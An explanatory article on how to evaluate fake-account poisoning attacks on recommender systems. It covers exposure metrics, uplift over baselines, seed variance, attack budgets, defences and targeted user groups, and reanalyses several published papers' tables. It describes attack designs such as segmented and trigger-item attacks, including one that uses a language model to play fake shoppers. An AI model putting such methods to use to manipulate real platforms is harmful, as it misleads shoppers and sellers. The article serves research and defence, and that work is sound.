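So Wang and colleagues must have normalised NDCG in another way. In their table, 105 of the 107 non-zero results fall below the minimum. Dividing every score by the same number wouldn't fully explain this. For the same Amazon item, MRR is exactly a tenth of HR both before any attack (0.0020 and 0.02) and after one of the competing attacks (0.0540 and 0.54). All the hits must then have been in tenth place both times, so NDCG should be the same fraction of HR. But it is 17.5% of HR before the attack and 12.4% after it.

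Some results in the table also fail the MRR check. Leg-UP, an attack that uses a neural network to generate fake users, has an HR of 0.1000 and an MRR of 0.0021 for an unpopular film, but the MRR must be at least 0.0100 with that HR. Four other results are below their minimum MRR by more than rounding could explain, including one with an HR of 0.58 and an MRR of 0.0514.

The columns may not all come from the same runs. Wang and colleagues say they averaged five runs for each target item, yet every hit ratio in the table is a multiple of 0.02, which is one user in 50. Averages of five runs would usually include values in between, such as 0.144. If the hit ratios came from single runs and the other measures from averages, the MRR check could fail without any error in the attack itself. The hit ratios may well be right, but the table isn't a reliable guide to how high in the list the attacks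 put their targets.

### From a place in the list to attention

MRR and NDCG give more weight to higher positions, but the weights are set by convention. To estimate how many people notice the target item, an evaluator needs to know how likely a user is to look at each position.

Research on fair ranking has studied how an item's position affects the attention it gets. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example in which a website ranks six job applicants for employers. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the men take the top three places. If attention falls with rank as it does in NDCG, the men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, although their average scores differ by only 0.03. An attacker can exploit the same effect when competing items have nearly equal scores, because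 a small rise in the target's score can then bring it much more attention.

*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines the position bias of a place as the fraction of users who examine the item there. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) gives a formula for an item's exposure that adds up these fractions, each multiplied by the probability that the item is in that place. Averaged over users, the exposure of a target item is

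$$\mathrm{Exposure@}K(t) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P_u(t, j)\, v_j$$

P_u(t, j) is the probability that the recommender puts the target in place j for user u, and v_j is the probability that a user looks at place j. If the recommender always shows a user the same list, P_u(t, j) is 1 for one place and 0 for the others. The formula also covers recommenders whose lists vary between visits.

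Setting v_j to 1 for every position gives the hit ratio, which amounts to assuming that everyone looks at the whole list. Weights of 1/j give MRR, and weights of 1/log₂(1 + j) give NDCG.

*Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) takes its weights from two models of how people browse. The first comes from a measure called rank-biased precision. A user starts at the top and, after each item, continues to the next with a fixed probability γ, known as patience. The chance of reaching place j is then

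$$v_j = \gamma^{\,j-1}$$

In the second model, users also stop when they find something they want. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a shared test of search systems, uses this version:

$$v_j = \gamma^{\,j-1}\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}(1 - s_i)$$

Here s_i is the probability that a user who looks at the item in place i stops there. The target's exposure now depends on both its place and the quality of the items above it.

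The choice of model can change which attack looks better. Suppose after attack A the stove is ninth in all 192 lists that contain it, and after attack B it is second in all 48 lists that contain it. Patience is 0.95 in both models, and in the second model users also have a 20% chance of stopping at each item.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the stove | 9 | 2 |
| Hits | 192 | 48 |
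| Chance of a look, patience only | 66% | 95% |
| Expected number of people who look | 127 | 46 |
| Chance of a look, patience and stopping | 11% | 76% |
| Expected number of people who look | 21 | 36 |

Attack A reaches more people if shoppers keep browsing, and attack B reaches more if they stop at the first item they like. The standard measures also rank the attacks differently. Attack B scores higher on MRR, with reciprocal ranks that add up to 24, compared with 21.3 for attack A. Attack A scores higher on NDCG, with discounted gains that add up to 57.8, compared with 30.3 for attack B. Evaluators who report only one of these measures are therefore assuming a browsing model, perhaps without meaning to.

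Exposure, like the hit ratio, has an expected value under random placement. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) defines it as the exposure an item would get if the system put the whole collection in random order. For a list of K places, it is the sum of the weights divided by the number of items in the catalogue. With patience of 0.95 and no stopping, the ten weights add up to 8.0, so a random item among 10,000 has an exposure of 0.08%, which is equivalent to less than one of the stove's 960 eligible users.

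Platforms can estimate the weights from real users' behaviour. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* mentions eye-tracking, which measures attention directly, and swap experiments, which estimate it by exchanging items between positions. Researchers who attack a public dataset usually have neither, so they should report exposure for several plausible values of patience. Publishing the number of hits at each position is better still, because readers can then apply their own weights.

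Lam and Riedl examined the logs of 137,991 recommendation searches on MovieLens, a working site, and used top-40 lists because the median search ended within the first 40 items. In the patience model, a median of 40 corresponds to γ = 0.983. The model then predicts that 75% of searches end within 80 items, close to the 79% in the logs, although it can't reproduce the few very long searches. At this γ, 87% of users would reach ninth place, so a hit's position within a top-10 list would hardly matter.

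However, MovieLens may be a poor guide to other services. Its users were deliberately looking for films, and the logs record which items the site displayed, not which items people looked at. Lam and Riedl note that users may browse less deeply elsewhere, and cite a study of search engines in which 54% of users viewed only one page of results per session.

### From an offline hit to a sale

Even a well-chosen browsing model uses the ranked list from the experiment, which may differ from the list users see on a live platform. Most experiments train one model on a fixed dataset and sort the catalogue by its scores. A live platform may leave the target item out during candidate generation, move it down during re-ranking, or filter it out because it is out of stock or its seller is under review.

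Suppose attack A's 192 hits come from an offline test. In the live shop, the first stage retrieves the stove for half of these people, and a stock filter then removes it for a tenth of those, which leaves it in about 86 lists. If the stove stays in ninth place and shoppers behave as in the second browsing model, about 10 of these 86 people will look at it when each visits once. If one in 20 of those who look buys it, the seller can expect half a sale from each round of visits. These rates are invented, but they show how 192 offline hits could lead to very few sales.

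Repeated visits help the attacker. A user with an 11% chance of noticing the stove on each visit has a 69% chance of noticing it at least once in ten visits, if the list stays the same and the visits are independent. The visits probably aren't fully independent, because someone who never scrolls past the third item on early visits is unlikely to do so on later ones.

If real customers click on or buy the promoted item, their activity enters the training data and further supports the recommendation. Lam and Riedl cite experiments by Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction on the screen, whether or not it was accurate. Manipulated predictions could therefore shift genuine ratings, which would then influence other users. An offline test that retrains the recommender once on fixed data misses this effect, so it can understate an attack's success as well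 as overstate it.

There is little public evidence from large platforms. Seminario wrote in 2015 that nobody had studied these attacks "in the wild", and that operators were reluctant to share details for security, privacy and business reasons. The effects of public incidents are also hard to measure. Seminario describes a case in which Amazon removed a link to a sex manual that its recommender had displayed alongside a well-known televangelist's spiritual guide. Nobody outside the company could tell how many customers saw the link or bought the manual because of it.

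Researchers have attacked live sites too. Mao and colleagues cite Xing and colleagues, who injected fake clicks into YouTube, Google and Amazon through other people's browsers, and Yang and colleagues, who attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. These studies are evidence that false activity can reach real recommenders. But outsiders can inspect only their own recommendations or those of volunteers, so they can't compute a hit ratio over the platform's users.

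Mao and colleagues write that their results, which come from public datasets, are not direct evidence of how the attack would perform on an industrial platform, where an attacker would also face the cost of opening accounts, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity. A platform's operator can better measure the outcome because it can use its logs to count how many real users had the target on their screens, how many clicked on it and how many bought it.

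## Separating the attack's effect from the baseline and from chance

The stove had 12 hits without an attack and 192 after attack A. Lists also vary from one training run to the next, so an evaluator needs to know how much of that difference could be due to chance.

### Training with and without the attack

The basic comparison has four steps:

1. Train the recommender on the real data alone and save every real user's top-K list.
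2. Add the fake data, train again with the same settings and save the real users' lists again.
3. Count the lists that contain the target item in each case. Use the same eligible users both times and leave out the fake users.
4. Repeat the comparison with new random seeds and with several target items. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines things like the model's starting values.

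Uplift is the measure after the attack minus the same measure without it. For the exposure ratio of one target item,

$$\text{Uplift} = \mathrm{ER@}K_{\text{attack}} - \mathrm{ER@}K_{\text{no attack}} = \frac{G - L}{|U_t|}$$

G (gained) is the number of users who have the target in their list only with the attack, and L (lost) is the number who have it only without the attack. The uplift is (192 − 12)/960 = 18.75 percentage points for attack A and (48 − 12)/960 = 3.75 points for attack B.

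Suppose 9 of the original 12 users still see the stove after attack A, and 8 still see it after attack B. Attack A then gained 183 users and lost 3, while attack B gained 40 and lost 4. The losses may matter to the seller, because the users who saw the stove without any attack were probably among the most likely to want it.

Top-K lists can change without an attack, simply because a recommender is retrained with a different random seed. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (Betello, Siciliano and colleagues, 2023) trained each of two recommenders twice on the same data, with different seeds. On MovieLens-1M, most accuracy measures changed by less than 1%, and none by more than 3.5%. The top-20 lists changed much more. Their average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either,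 was 0.57 for one recommender and 0.35 for the other. This means the two lists shared roughly 14 and 10 films out of 20, respectively. On a dataset of visits to places in New York, one recommender's two lists shared only about 3 places out of 20.

Two trainings of the camping shop's recommender could therefore each put the stove in 12 users' lists, with only 6 users in common. Comparing them would show 6 users gained and 6 lost without any attack. An evaluator who reports gains and losses should also compute them for pairs of trainings without the attack. If 6 is typical, attack A's 183 gained users are mostly due to the attack, but the 4 users attack B lost could easily be due to chance.

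### Absolute and relative gains

Many papers report a relative gain, which is the uplift divided by the ratio without an attack. Attack A has a relative gain of 180/12, or 1,500%, and attack B has 300%. If the stove had started in only 2 lists and attack A had still added 180, the relative gain would be 9,000%, even though the attack would have reached the same number of additional people. If the stove had started in no lists, the relative gain would be undefined.

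*Band Together* (2026) reports both small and very small baselines. It studies attacks that alter a product's image and description instead of adding fake accounts. The experiments promote 100 unpopular Amazon products one at a time and average their top-50 hit ratios. VBPR and MMGCN are recommenders that use images and text.

| Products and recommender | Hit ratio, no attack | Hit ratio, attack | Uplift in points | Relative gain |
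|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products, VBPR | 0.667% | 3.865% | 3.198 | 479% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 1.886% | 1.872 | 13,282% |

The relative gain is about 28 times as large for clothing, but the uplift is smaller. The relative gain is also very sensitive to the baseline. The clothing dataset has 39,387 users, so its baseline of 0.014% is five or six people. Raising the baseline to 0.015% would add less than half a person but cut the relative gain by about 900 percentage points.

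Absolute uplift and relative gain can lead to opposite conclusions about which items are easier to promote. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tests RevAdv, an existing attack that uses fake accounts, on MovieLens-1M. The attack promotes five films at a time, and the hit ratio is the share of users whose top-20 list contains at least one of them. With popular films, the hit ratio rises from 8.71% to 11.07%, an uplift of 2.36 percentage points and a relative gain of 27%. With unpopular films, it rises from 0.26% to 0.49%, an uplift of 0.23 percentage points but a relative gain of 88%.

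A relative gain is also meaningless unless the reader knows the baseline. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* proposes an add-on for existing attacks and reports that, with RevAdv as the base attack, the add-on raises the hit ratio by 48% on one recommender and 27% on another. Those percentages match the gains over no attack, while the gains over RevAdv alone are 30% and 5%. The paper also reports a 600% improvement, this time over RevAdv, in the difference between two groups' hit ratios, which rose from 0.0014 to 0.0105, or about 0.9 percentage points.

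It is best to give both hit ratios and the uplift in points. Readers can then work out the relative gain themselves.

### A crude attack with the same budget

Comparing recommendations with and without the attack doesn't show whether the design of the fake data mattered, because almost any change to the data alters some lists. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022), a tiny random change to the training data altered every user's top-10 list, even with fixed seeds. Fake accounts in a promotion attack usually interact with the target too, which makes it look more popular whatever else they contain.

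The second comparison should be with a crude attack that has the same target, number of fake accounts and number of interactions per account, but with the other items chosen at random. The difference between the two attacks' uplifts is the benefit of the more careful design.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* compares attacks with both no attack and random fake accounts, with fake users equal to 1% of real ones. On one matrix factorisation model, the average hit ratio over ten runs is 6.14% without an attack and 6.20% with random fake accounts. The paper gives a spread of ±0.7 points for the random attack, so the 0.06-point increase is indistinguishable from zero. RevAdv reaches 7.43% and the best attack 8.08%, so nearly all of their increase comes from their design.

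Simple attacks sometimes match or beat more sophisticated ones. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play fake shoppers who choose, rate and review products. They compared this with older attacks that follow fixed rules, using fake users equal to 5% of real ones and averaging over ten target items. On one recommender, the new attack had an HR@10 of 18.91% for books and one older attack had 18.86%, a difference of about two people among 3,441. For pet supplies, the older attack did better, at 11.60% against 9.34%. On a second recommender, the same older attack did far worse than the new one for books, at 2.02% against 5.48%. An evaluator should therefore test several simple attacks and compare the new one with the best of them in each setting.

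Gu and colleagues don't give hit ratios without an attack, so readers can't compute how much either method raised them. A crude attack can't replace that baseline, partly because it can reduce the target's exposure. In *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* (2022), two simple attacks did so on FilmTrust, a dataset of film ratings, so an attack with no effect would have looked successful by comparison.

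### Chance and repeated training

Attack B put the stove in the lists of 30 of the 50 eligible hikers, or 60%. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, but it treats the hikers as independent when their lists all come from one trained model. If a training run happens to leave the stove's vector slightly closer to the hikers' vectors, many of their lists change together. Counting more users from the same run doesn't remove this source of error, so the independent unit is the training run.

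Differences between random seeds can be large. In *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023), one recommender's accuracy, measured by MRR@20, ranged from 0.159 to 0.250 across many seeds. The typical difference is smaller than this gap between the worst and best seeds, but a researcher who reports only one run could, by luck or by choice, report either extreme.

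Suppose the shop repeats the comparison for attack B six times, each time with a new seed, and counts hits among all 960 eligible users.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, no attack | 12 | 9 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Hits, attack B | 48 | 31 | 62 | 40 | 66 | 41 | 48 |
| Uplift in users | 36 | 22 | 47 | 29 | 52 | 30 | 36 |

The six uplifts have a standard deviation s of 11.5. The usual 95% interval for their mean is

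$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 36 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{11.5}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 36 \pm 12$$

Here n is the number of runs, and t is 2.57 for six runs. The interval is 24 to 48 users, or 2.5 to 5.0 percentage points. If about 40 users are gained and 4 lost per run, wrongly treating the 6 × 960 = 5,760 results as independent would narrow the interval to about 31 to 41 users.

*Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) is a good model for reporting such results, although it compares the accuracy of two recommenders, not the success of an attack. It lists the result for each of seven seeds and gives the average difference, 0.0107, with a 95% interval from 0.0021 to 0.0193. It also reports an exact sign-flip test, and all seven differences favoured the same recommender. If the two were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all seven would agree with probability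 2/2⁷, or 0.016. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031 with six runs and 0.0625 with five, so an experiment with five runs can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on this test, however strong the attack.

Two training runs with the same seed, one with the attack and one without, can still differ by chance. For example, adding fake users can change the order in which the program processes the data, and therefore which random numbers it uses for each real user's data. Pairing runs by seed is still reasonable, but it won't cancel all the noise.

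Results also vary by target item, since an attack might work for one stove and fail for a similar one. The evaluator should say which items were candidates, draw the targets at random before seeing any results, and report the uplift for each target. If ten items are tested with five training runs each, the 50 results are not independent. For a claim about items in general, it is safer to average the five uplifts for each item and base the interval on the ten averages.

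*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* changes the targets, the initial fake data and the seeds together in each of its ten runs. Its ± figures therefore combine several sources of variation, and readers can't tell which matters most. These figures also don't explain a discrepancy in the baselines. For the SimGCL recommender on MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio without an attack is 1.52% in one table and 2.42% in another. The best attack in the first table reaches 2.44%, so almost all of its uplift would disappear if the second baseline were correct. Training without an attack should be repeated as many times as training with one, as part of the same experiment.

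### IndirectAD and its handful of hits

*IndirectAD*, by Mao and colleagues, compares its attack with no attack and with an earlier attack by Tang and colleagues, which promotes the target directly. In IndirectAD, fake accounts link the target to a second item, called the trigger, which is easier to promote to the intended users. Raising the trigger in the rankings also raises the target. The main results for Amazon Books on a matrix factorisation model are as follows.

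| Fake accounts | HR@20, no attack | HR@20, earlier attack | HR@20, IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 0 | 0 | 1.1429% |
| 5 (0.05%) | 0 | 0 | 0.3810% |

These figures come from a target group with similar tastes. Mao and colleagues don't give the group's size, but its hit ratios are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.1429% is 12 hits and 0.3810% is 4.

The 12 hits may not come from 12 different people. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues target a random third of the users. They design the attack on half of the dataset's 21,965 users, and a third of that half is 3,661. Nearly all the hit ratios in that experiment are multiples of 1/25,627, and 25,627 is exactly 7 × 3,661, so they seem to have pooled seven target items or seven runs. Since 1,050 is 7 × 150, the main result may mean 12 hits in seven tests on a group of 150, or an average of fewer than two people per test.

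If the 1,050 results were independent, the exact 95% interval for the hit ratio would be about 0.6% to 2.0% for 12 hits and 0.1% to 1.0% for 4 hits. These intervals overlap, and even 0 hits would be compatible with a true hit ratio of up to 0.35%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because users in the same run share a model.

The earlier attack's zero is also uncertain. For the random group, with ten fake accounts and the same model, its HR@20 is 0 in one table and 0.3059% in another that describes the same settings. IndirectAD's HR@20 also rises, from 0.4019% to 0.7375%. Its lead over the earlier attack is similar in both tables (0.40 and 0.43 percentage points), but the ratio between their scores falls from infinite to 2.4. With five fake accounts, the second set of results gives IndirectAD 0.1857% and the earlier attack 0.1530%. This difference is about one person in a group of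 3,661, and is smaller than the ± figure given for IndirectAD.

Variation in the baseline is easier to see in the results for items that are already popular. On ItemAE, a neural network recommender, IndirectAD raises HR@20 from 0.5385% to 0.9326% with ten fake accounts, an uplift of 0.39 points and a relative gain of 73%. The earlier attack adds 0.07 points. But the test with five accounts has a separate no-attack baseline of 0.6360%, about 0.10 points higher than the first. That difference is larger than both the earlier attack's uplift and the 0.07 points that IndirectAD adds with five accounts. IndirectAD's uplift with ten accounts is more convincing, since it would still be 0.30 points against the higher baseline.

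On MovieLens-1M, chance could entirely explain some of the results. For the recommender Mult-VAE, the two hit ratios without an attack are 6.41% and 7.04%, and IndirectAD's hit ratio at the 0.1% budget is between the two, at 6.72%. The budgets are also tiny. A 0.05% budget would be three fake accounts if it were calculated from all 6,040 users, but Mao and colleagues calculate it from half of them and round down, which leaves one.

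One comparison in the paper may also break the rule that compared results should count the same users. Mao and colleagues test a simpler way of choosing the trigger and report an HR@20 of 0.5268%, against 1.1429% for their own method, IndirectAD. But 0.5268% is not a multiple of 1/1,050, as a hit rate over 1,050 users would be. All six results for the simpler method fit groups of 3,661 users, so they probably come from the random group, where IndirectAD reached 0.4019% on the same model. If this reading is right, the simpler method did better on two of the three recommenders, although the table shows it doing worse.

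There is still good evidence that a few accounts can have some effect. With the 0.1% budget, IndirectAD had between 7 and 12 hits in all six tests on Amazon Books and the games platform Steam, while the earlier attack never had more than 1. But the size of the effect is much less certain than results reported to four decimal places suggest.

### Success against budget

Mao and colleagues say that IndirectAD reduces the number of accounts an attack needs from at least 1% of users to 0.05%. A direct test would add accounts to the earlier attack until its uplift matched IndirectAD's. Their experiments cover only 0.1% and 0.05%, so readers can't tell how many accounts the earlier attack would need.

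Plotting uplift against budget answers this kind of question. Suppose the shop tests attack A and a crude attack at several budgets and finds these average uplifts.

| Fake accounts | Share of real users | Uplift in users, attack A | Uplift in users, crude attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | 1% | 180 | 60 |
| 20 | 2% | 310 | 290 |

With 10 accounts, attack A reaches three times as many additional users as the crude attack, but with 20 it is barely ahead. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could honestly report either a large advantage or almost none. The table also shows that the crude attack needs between 10 and 20 accounts to match what attack A does with 10, so the careful design saves the attacker less than half the accounts.

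Each point on the curve of uplift against budget needs its own repeated trainings and interval. The attacker should redesign the fake data for each budget, since the best 5 accounts may not be a subset of the best 20. The curve should start at zero accounts, where the spread between trainings without an attack indicates how large an uplift must be to distinguish it from chance. Giving the number of accounts as well as the percentage shows when a budget is only one or two accounts.

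In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, the budget of fake accounts ranges from 1% to 9% of users. Success increases with the budget, and more steeply on MovieLens-1M than on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the catalogues, 3,232 and 14,007 items respectively. As each fake account interacted with more items, the attacks became more successful and then less so. Evaluations that plot success against the number of fake accounts should therefore keep the number of interactions per account fixed and report it.

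### Results with a defence switched on

The survey by Wang and colleagues divides defences into two broad types, those that filter out suspicious data before training and those that change the training so that bad data does less harm. Either type can change the recommendations even when there is no attack. The evaluator therefore needs results for all four combinations of attack or no attack and defence or no defence, and should report accuracy alongside them.

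Suppose the shop tries two defences against attack A. One is a filter that removes suspicious accounts. The other shows everyone the same ten bestsellers instead of personal recommendations.

| Defence | Stove hits, no attack | Stove hits, attack A | Uplift in users | Accuracy hit ratio, no attack | Accuracy hit ratio, attack A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 192 | 180 | 20% | 20% |
| Filter | 12 | 60 | 48 | 19% | 19% |
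| Bestsellers for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% | 7% |

The shop would do better with the filter than with the bestseller list. The list is a perfect defence if we count only the stove's hits, but it also removes about two-thirds of the useful recommendations.

*Band Together* reports nearly everything in such a table. On baby products, its stronger attack raises the hit ratio on the undefended MMGCN recommender from 0.622% to 3.399%. With the paper's main defence, the ratio rises only from 0.479% to 0.519%, so the uplift falls from 2.78 percentage points to 0.04. The defence also lowers Recall@10, which here is the same as the accuracy hit ratio, by 17%, from 0.0413 to 0.0341. Across all six combinations of dataset and recommender, the loss ranges from 5% to 18%. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is, because users get less accurate recommendations even when there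 is no attack.

Relative gains are also a poor measure of how well a defence works. With the same defence and attack, MMGCN's hit ratio for clothing rises from 0.015% to 0.032%, a relative gain of 119%. Without the defence it reaches 9.035%, so the defence blocks nearly all of the attack's effect. VBPR's relative gain for baby products is similar, at 149%, but its hit ratio rises by 0.92 percentage points, about 50 times as much as MMGCN's.

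*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* tests three defences but reports only hit ratios under attack, without each defended model's accuracy or its hit ratio when there is no attack. One defence lowers RevAdv's HR@10 from 1.25% to 1.13%, but the share of the attack's uplift that this removes depends on the missing baseline. It would be 80% if the hit ratio without an attack were 1.10%, but only 16% if it were 0.50%. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* compares its defended results with the model's performance before the attack, and reports accuracy separately. A defence should bring the target's hit ratio back to about its normal level, because pushing it to zero would punish a seller whose product some people want.

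Defences can also change which users are counted. A filter may delete some real users by mistake, but those people still use the shop, so the evaluator should keep them in the denominator. Some defences add their own fake users to make the model more robust, and the evaluator should exclude these along with the attacker's. Average accuracy can also hide the harm a defence does to some users. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that defences which treat all users alike struggle to protect vulnerable users without worsening recommendations for people the attack doesn't affect. Reporting accuracy separately for the unaffected users would reveal this harm.

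For defences that detect fake accounts, papers often report AUC, the probability that a random fake account gets a higher suspicion score than a random real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means that fake accounts usually got lower scores than real ones. Mao and colleagues tested an existing detector on IndirectAD and found AUCs of at most 0.22, which they call extremely low. A defender who reversed the scores would get at least 0.78, but would have to know to reverse them, perhaps from simulated attacks. IndirectAD, which got more hits than the earlier attack, was also easier for a second detector to identify. That detector looks at how often pairs of items occur together, and its AUCs at the 0.1% budget were 0.72 for IndirectAD and 0.60 for the earlier attack.

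## Attacking a chosen group: success inside it and spillover outside

The seller of the camping stove cares most about hikers, so an evaluator should count them separately from everyone else. The shop has 50 eligible hikers and 910 other eligible users.

| | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikers who see the stove | 2 (4%) | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) |
| Others who see the stove | 10 (1.1%) | 182 (20%) | 18 (2.0%) |
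| All eligible users who see the stove | 12 (1.3%) | 192 (20%) | 48 (5%) |
| Hikers' share of the hits | 16.7% | 5.2% | 62.5% |

Attack A has the higher hit rate over all eligible users (20% against 5%), but attack B has the higher hit rate among hikers (60% against 20%). Hikers make up 5.2% of eligible users and received 5.2% of attack A's hits, so attack A reached them no more often than other users.

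Spillover is the number of hits an attack causes outside the target group. Ten non-hikers saw the stove without any attack, so the net spillover is 172 people for attack A and 8 for attack B.

Some papers compare the target group with all users instead of with everyone outside it. The rate for all users is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{ER}(\text{all}) = w\,\mathrm{ER}(\text{inside}) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{ER}(\text{outside})$$

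Here w is the group's share of eligible users. Attack B's rate for all users is 5%, but only 2% of non-hikers saw the stove. More than half of the users who saw it are hikers, so using the 5% rate to measure spillover would overstate it.

All these figures depend on who counts as a hiker. The shop could define the group by purchases, ratings, the recommender's own clusters or a customer survey, and each would give a different group. Whichever it uses, it should fix the group's membership before the attack, using only real data. Otherwise the attack could change who belongs to the group as well as what they see.

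### People who like the same items

Mobasher and colleagues tested a "segmented attack", in which fake profiles give top ratings to the target item and to a few items that the intended audience likes. Their main segment was horror fans in MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films. Users counted as horror fans if they had given 4 or 5 stars to any three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. For every combination of three of these films that at least 50 users liked, they drew 50 of those users at random, then averaged the results. They promoted 50 films, chosen to match the spread of ratings in the whole dataset.

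The attack had some effect among all users but worked far better inside the segment. The paper charts the results without giving exact figures. The hit-ratio chart for an attack with fake profiles equal to 1% of real ones, or about nine accounts, needs an axis that runs to 60%. For two simpler attacks on the same item-based recommender, the axis stops at 3%, which is also the chance that a randomly placed film would appear in a list of 50. A second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results.

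Mobasher and colleagues also varied how strictly they defined the segment. Using lists of 17 films, they compared users who liked at least one, two or three of the five horror films. Stricter definitions produced smaller segments and stronger attack effects inside them. A researcher can therefore improve the in-group result by narrowing the group, without changing the attack.

The same films define the segment and appear in the fake profiles, so the evaluation counts the people the profiles were built to resemble. A horror fan who never rated those five films is outside the segment, even though the seller of a horror film would want to reach that person just as much.

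*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule for its attack, AUSH, which uses a neural network to build fake profiles from parts of real users' profiles. A user counts as in-segment only if they gave 4 or 5 stars to all of the attack's selected items. The attack used three such items on MovieLens-100K, two on FilmTrust and one on an Amazon car-products dataset. On MovieLens, these were popular films from the target's own category. The other two datasets lack categories, so the selected items came from the most popular items overall, and being in-segment there means little more than liking one or two popular items.

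The experiment added 50 fake users and trained four recommenders. The table gives top-10 hit ratios on MovieLens-100K, averaged over five random target films. The "average attack" is an older method in which fake users give other films ratings close to each film's average, without targeting a particular audience.

| Recommender | AUSH, in-segment | AUSH, all users | Average attack, in-segment | Average attack, all users |
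|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF (matrix factorisation) | 25.4% | 18.5% | 21.5% | 17.9% |
| NNMF (neural matrix factorisation) | 11.7% | 17.0% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| U-AutoEncoder | 24.7% | 20.1% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| I-AutoEncoder | 14.9% | 9.9% | 4.9% | 10.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that AUSH affects in-segment users much more than users in general, and that the other attacks can't do this. Results on the two autoencoders (neural networks that reconstruct a table of ratings) mostly support this conclusion. On NNMF, however, AUSH did worse inside the segment than overall. On NMF, the average attack also did better inside the segment, although it wasn't aimed there, and so did an attack with random ratings. For rarely rated films, the random-rating attack reached 66.6% of the segment and 52.8% of all users, compared with 60.1% and 50.6% for AUSH.

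Some groups are easier to reach than others. People who have rated many popular films highly may respond more than other users to any attack, or may not respond to any, depending on the recommender. An in-group rate above the overall rate is therefore weak evidence of targeting. A better test is whether the gap is wider than it is for an untargeted attack with the same budget. AUSH passes this test against the average attack on three of the four recommenders. It narrowly fails on NNMF, where its in-group rate was about 5 points below its overall rate, versus about 4 points for the average attack. It also fails against the random attack on NMF when the target films are rarely rated.

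Newer attacks aren't always better at targeting. For the car products on U-AutoEncoder, the segmented attack reached 77.9% of in-segment users and 21.7% of all users, while the newer AUSH attack reached 1.7% and 0.5%.

### People who have used every item on a list

Yan and colleagues define a target group for implicit feedback, such as purchases or viewing records. The attacker chooses a list of items, and the group consists of all users who have interacted with every item on the list, whether or not they liked the items.

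Yan and colleagues describe such a group as older people, whom an attacker might recognise by their purchases of medications or canes. In their experiments, though, the item lists that define the groups are random samples of items that at least a fifth of users had interacted with, ten items for the MovieLens datasets and five for Steam. Anyone who has seen ten randomly chosen popular films has probably seen many films, so the resulting groups are likely to consist of heavy users with no particular age or taste in common.

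Even a well-chosen list only approximates a demographic trait. Suppose a shop has 200 older customers, and 50 customers, 40 of them older, have bought every item on the attacker's list. An attack that reaches 45 of those 50, including 36 of the older ones, has an exposure ratio of 90% in the group but reaches only 18% of the shop's older customers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge both sources of error, noting that older people buy many other things and younger people buy medications too.

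Mobasher and colleagues suggest that attackers might have demographic or marketing data for sorting users into segments, but they define their own segments by ratings. A direct test would use recorded ages, which the MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M datasets both include. A researcher could attack with a list of items and then count hits by age.

Zhang and colleagues use a list of one item. The attacker chooses this trigger, by default a popular item, and tries to make the recommendation of the target depend on it. A popular trigger can define a very large group, so spillover may look small only because few people are outside the group.

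An evaluator can also test a group whose members have nothing in common, such as a random third of users. A random group is a useful control because an attack that works through shared tastes cannot single out its members. The comparison also needs hit counts from outside the group. Mao and colleagues judge success by the hit ratio within the target group, which does not account for spillover.

### Clusters in the recommender's own vectors

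Target groups can also come from the recommender's own model. In *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, Shams and Leith apply k-means, a standard clustering method, to the model's user vectors. Each cluster contains users with similar tastes, even if they have used none of the same items. The clusters depend on the model and the number of clusters chosen, and an outside attacker would have to guess them.

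Shams and Leith generated artificial users whose ratings follow the patterns in MovieLens and in Goodreads, a site for rating books. Each dataset had four clusters, usually of 250 users each, and they averaged results over 50 datasets. When they added fake users designed to resemble one cluster, at least 90% of the fake users were assigned to that cluster.

All members of a cluster share one set of predicted ratings in this design. They would all see the same list, so a cluster's hit ratio could only be 0 or 100%. Partly for this reason, Shams and Leith measure how far the target's predicted rating rises as a share of the possible rise:

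$$\text{Relative change} = \frac{\text{rating after} - \text{rating before}}{5 - \text{rating before}}$$

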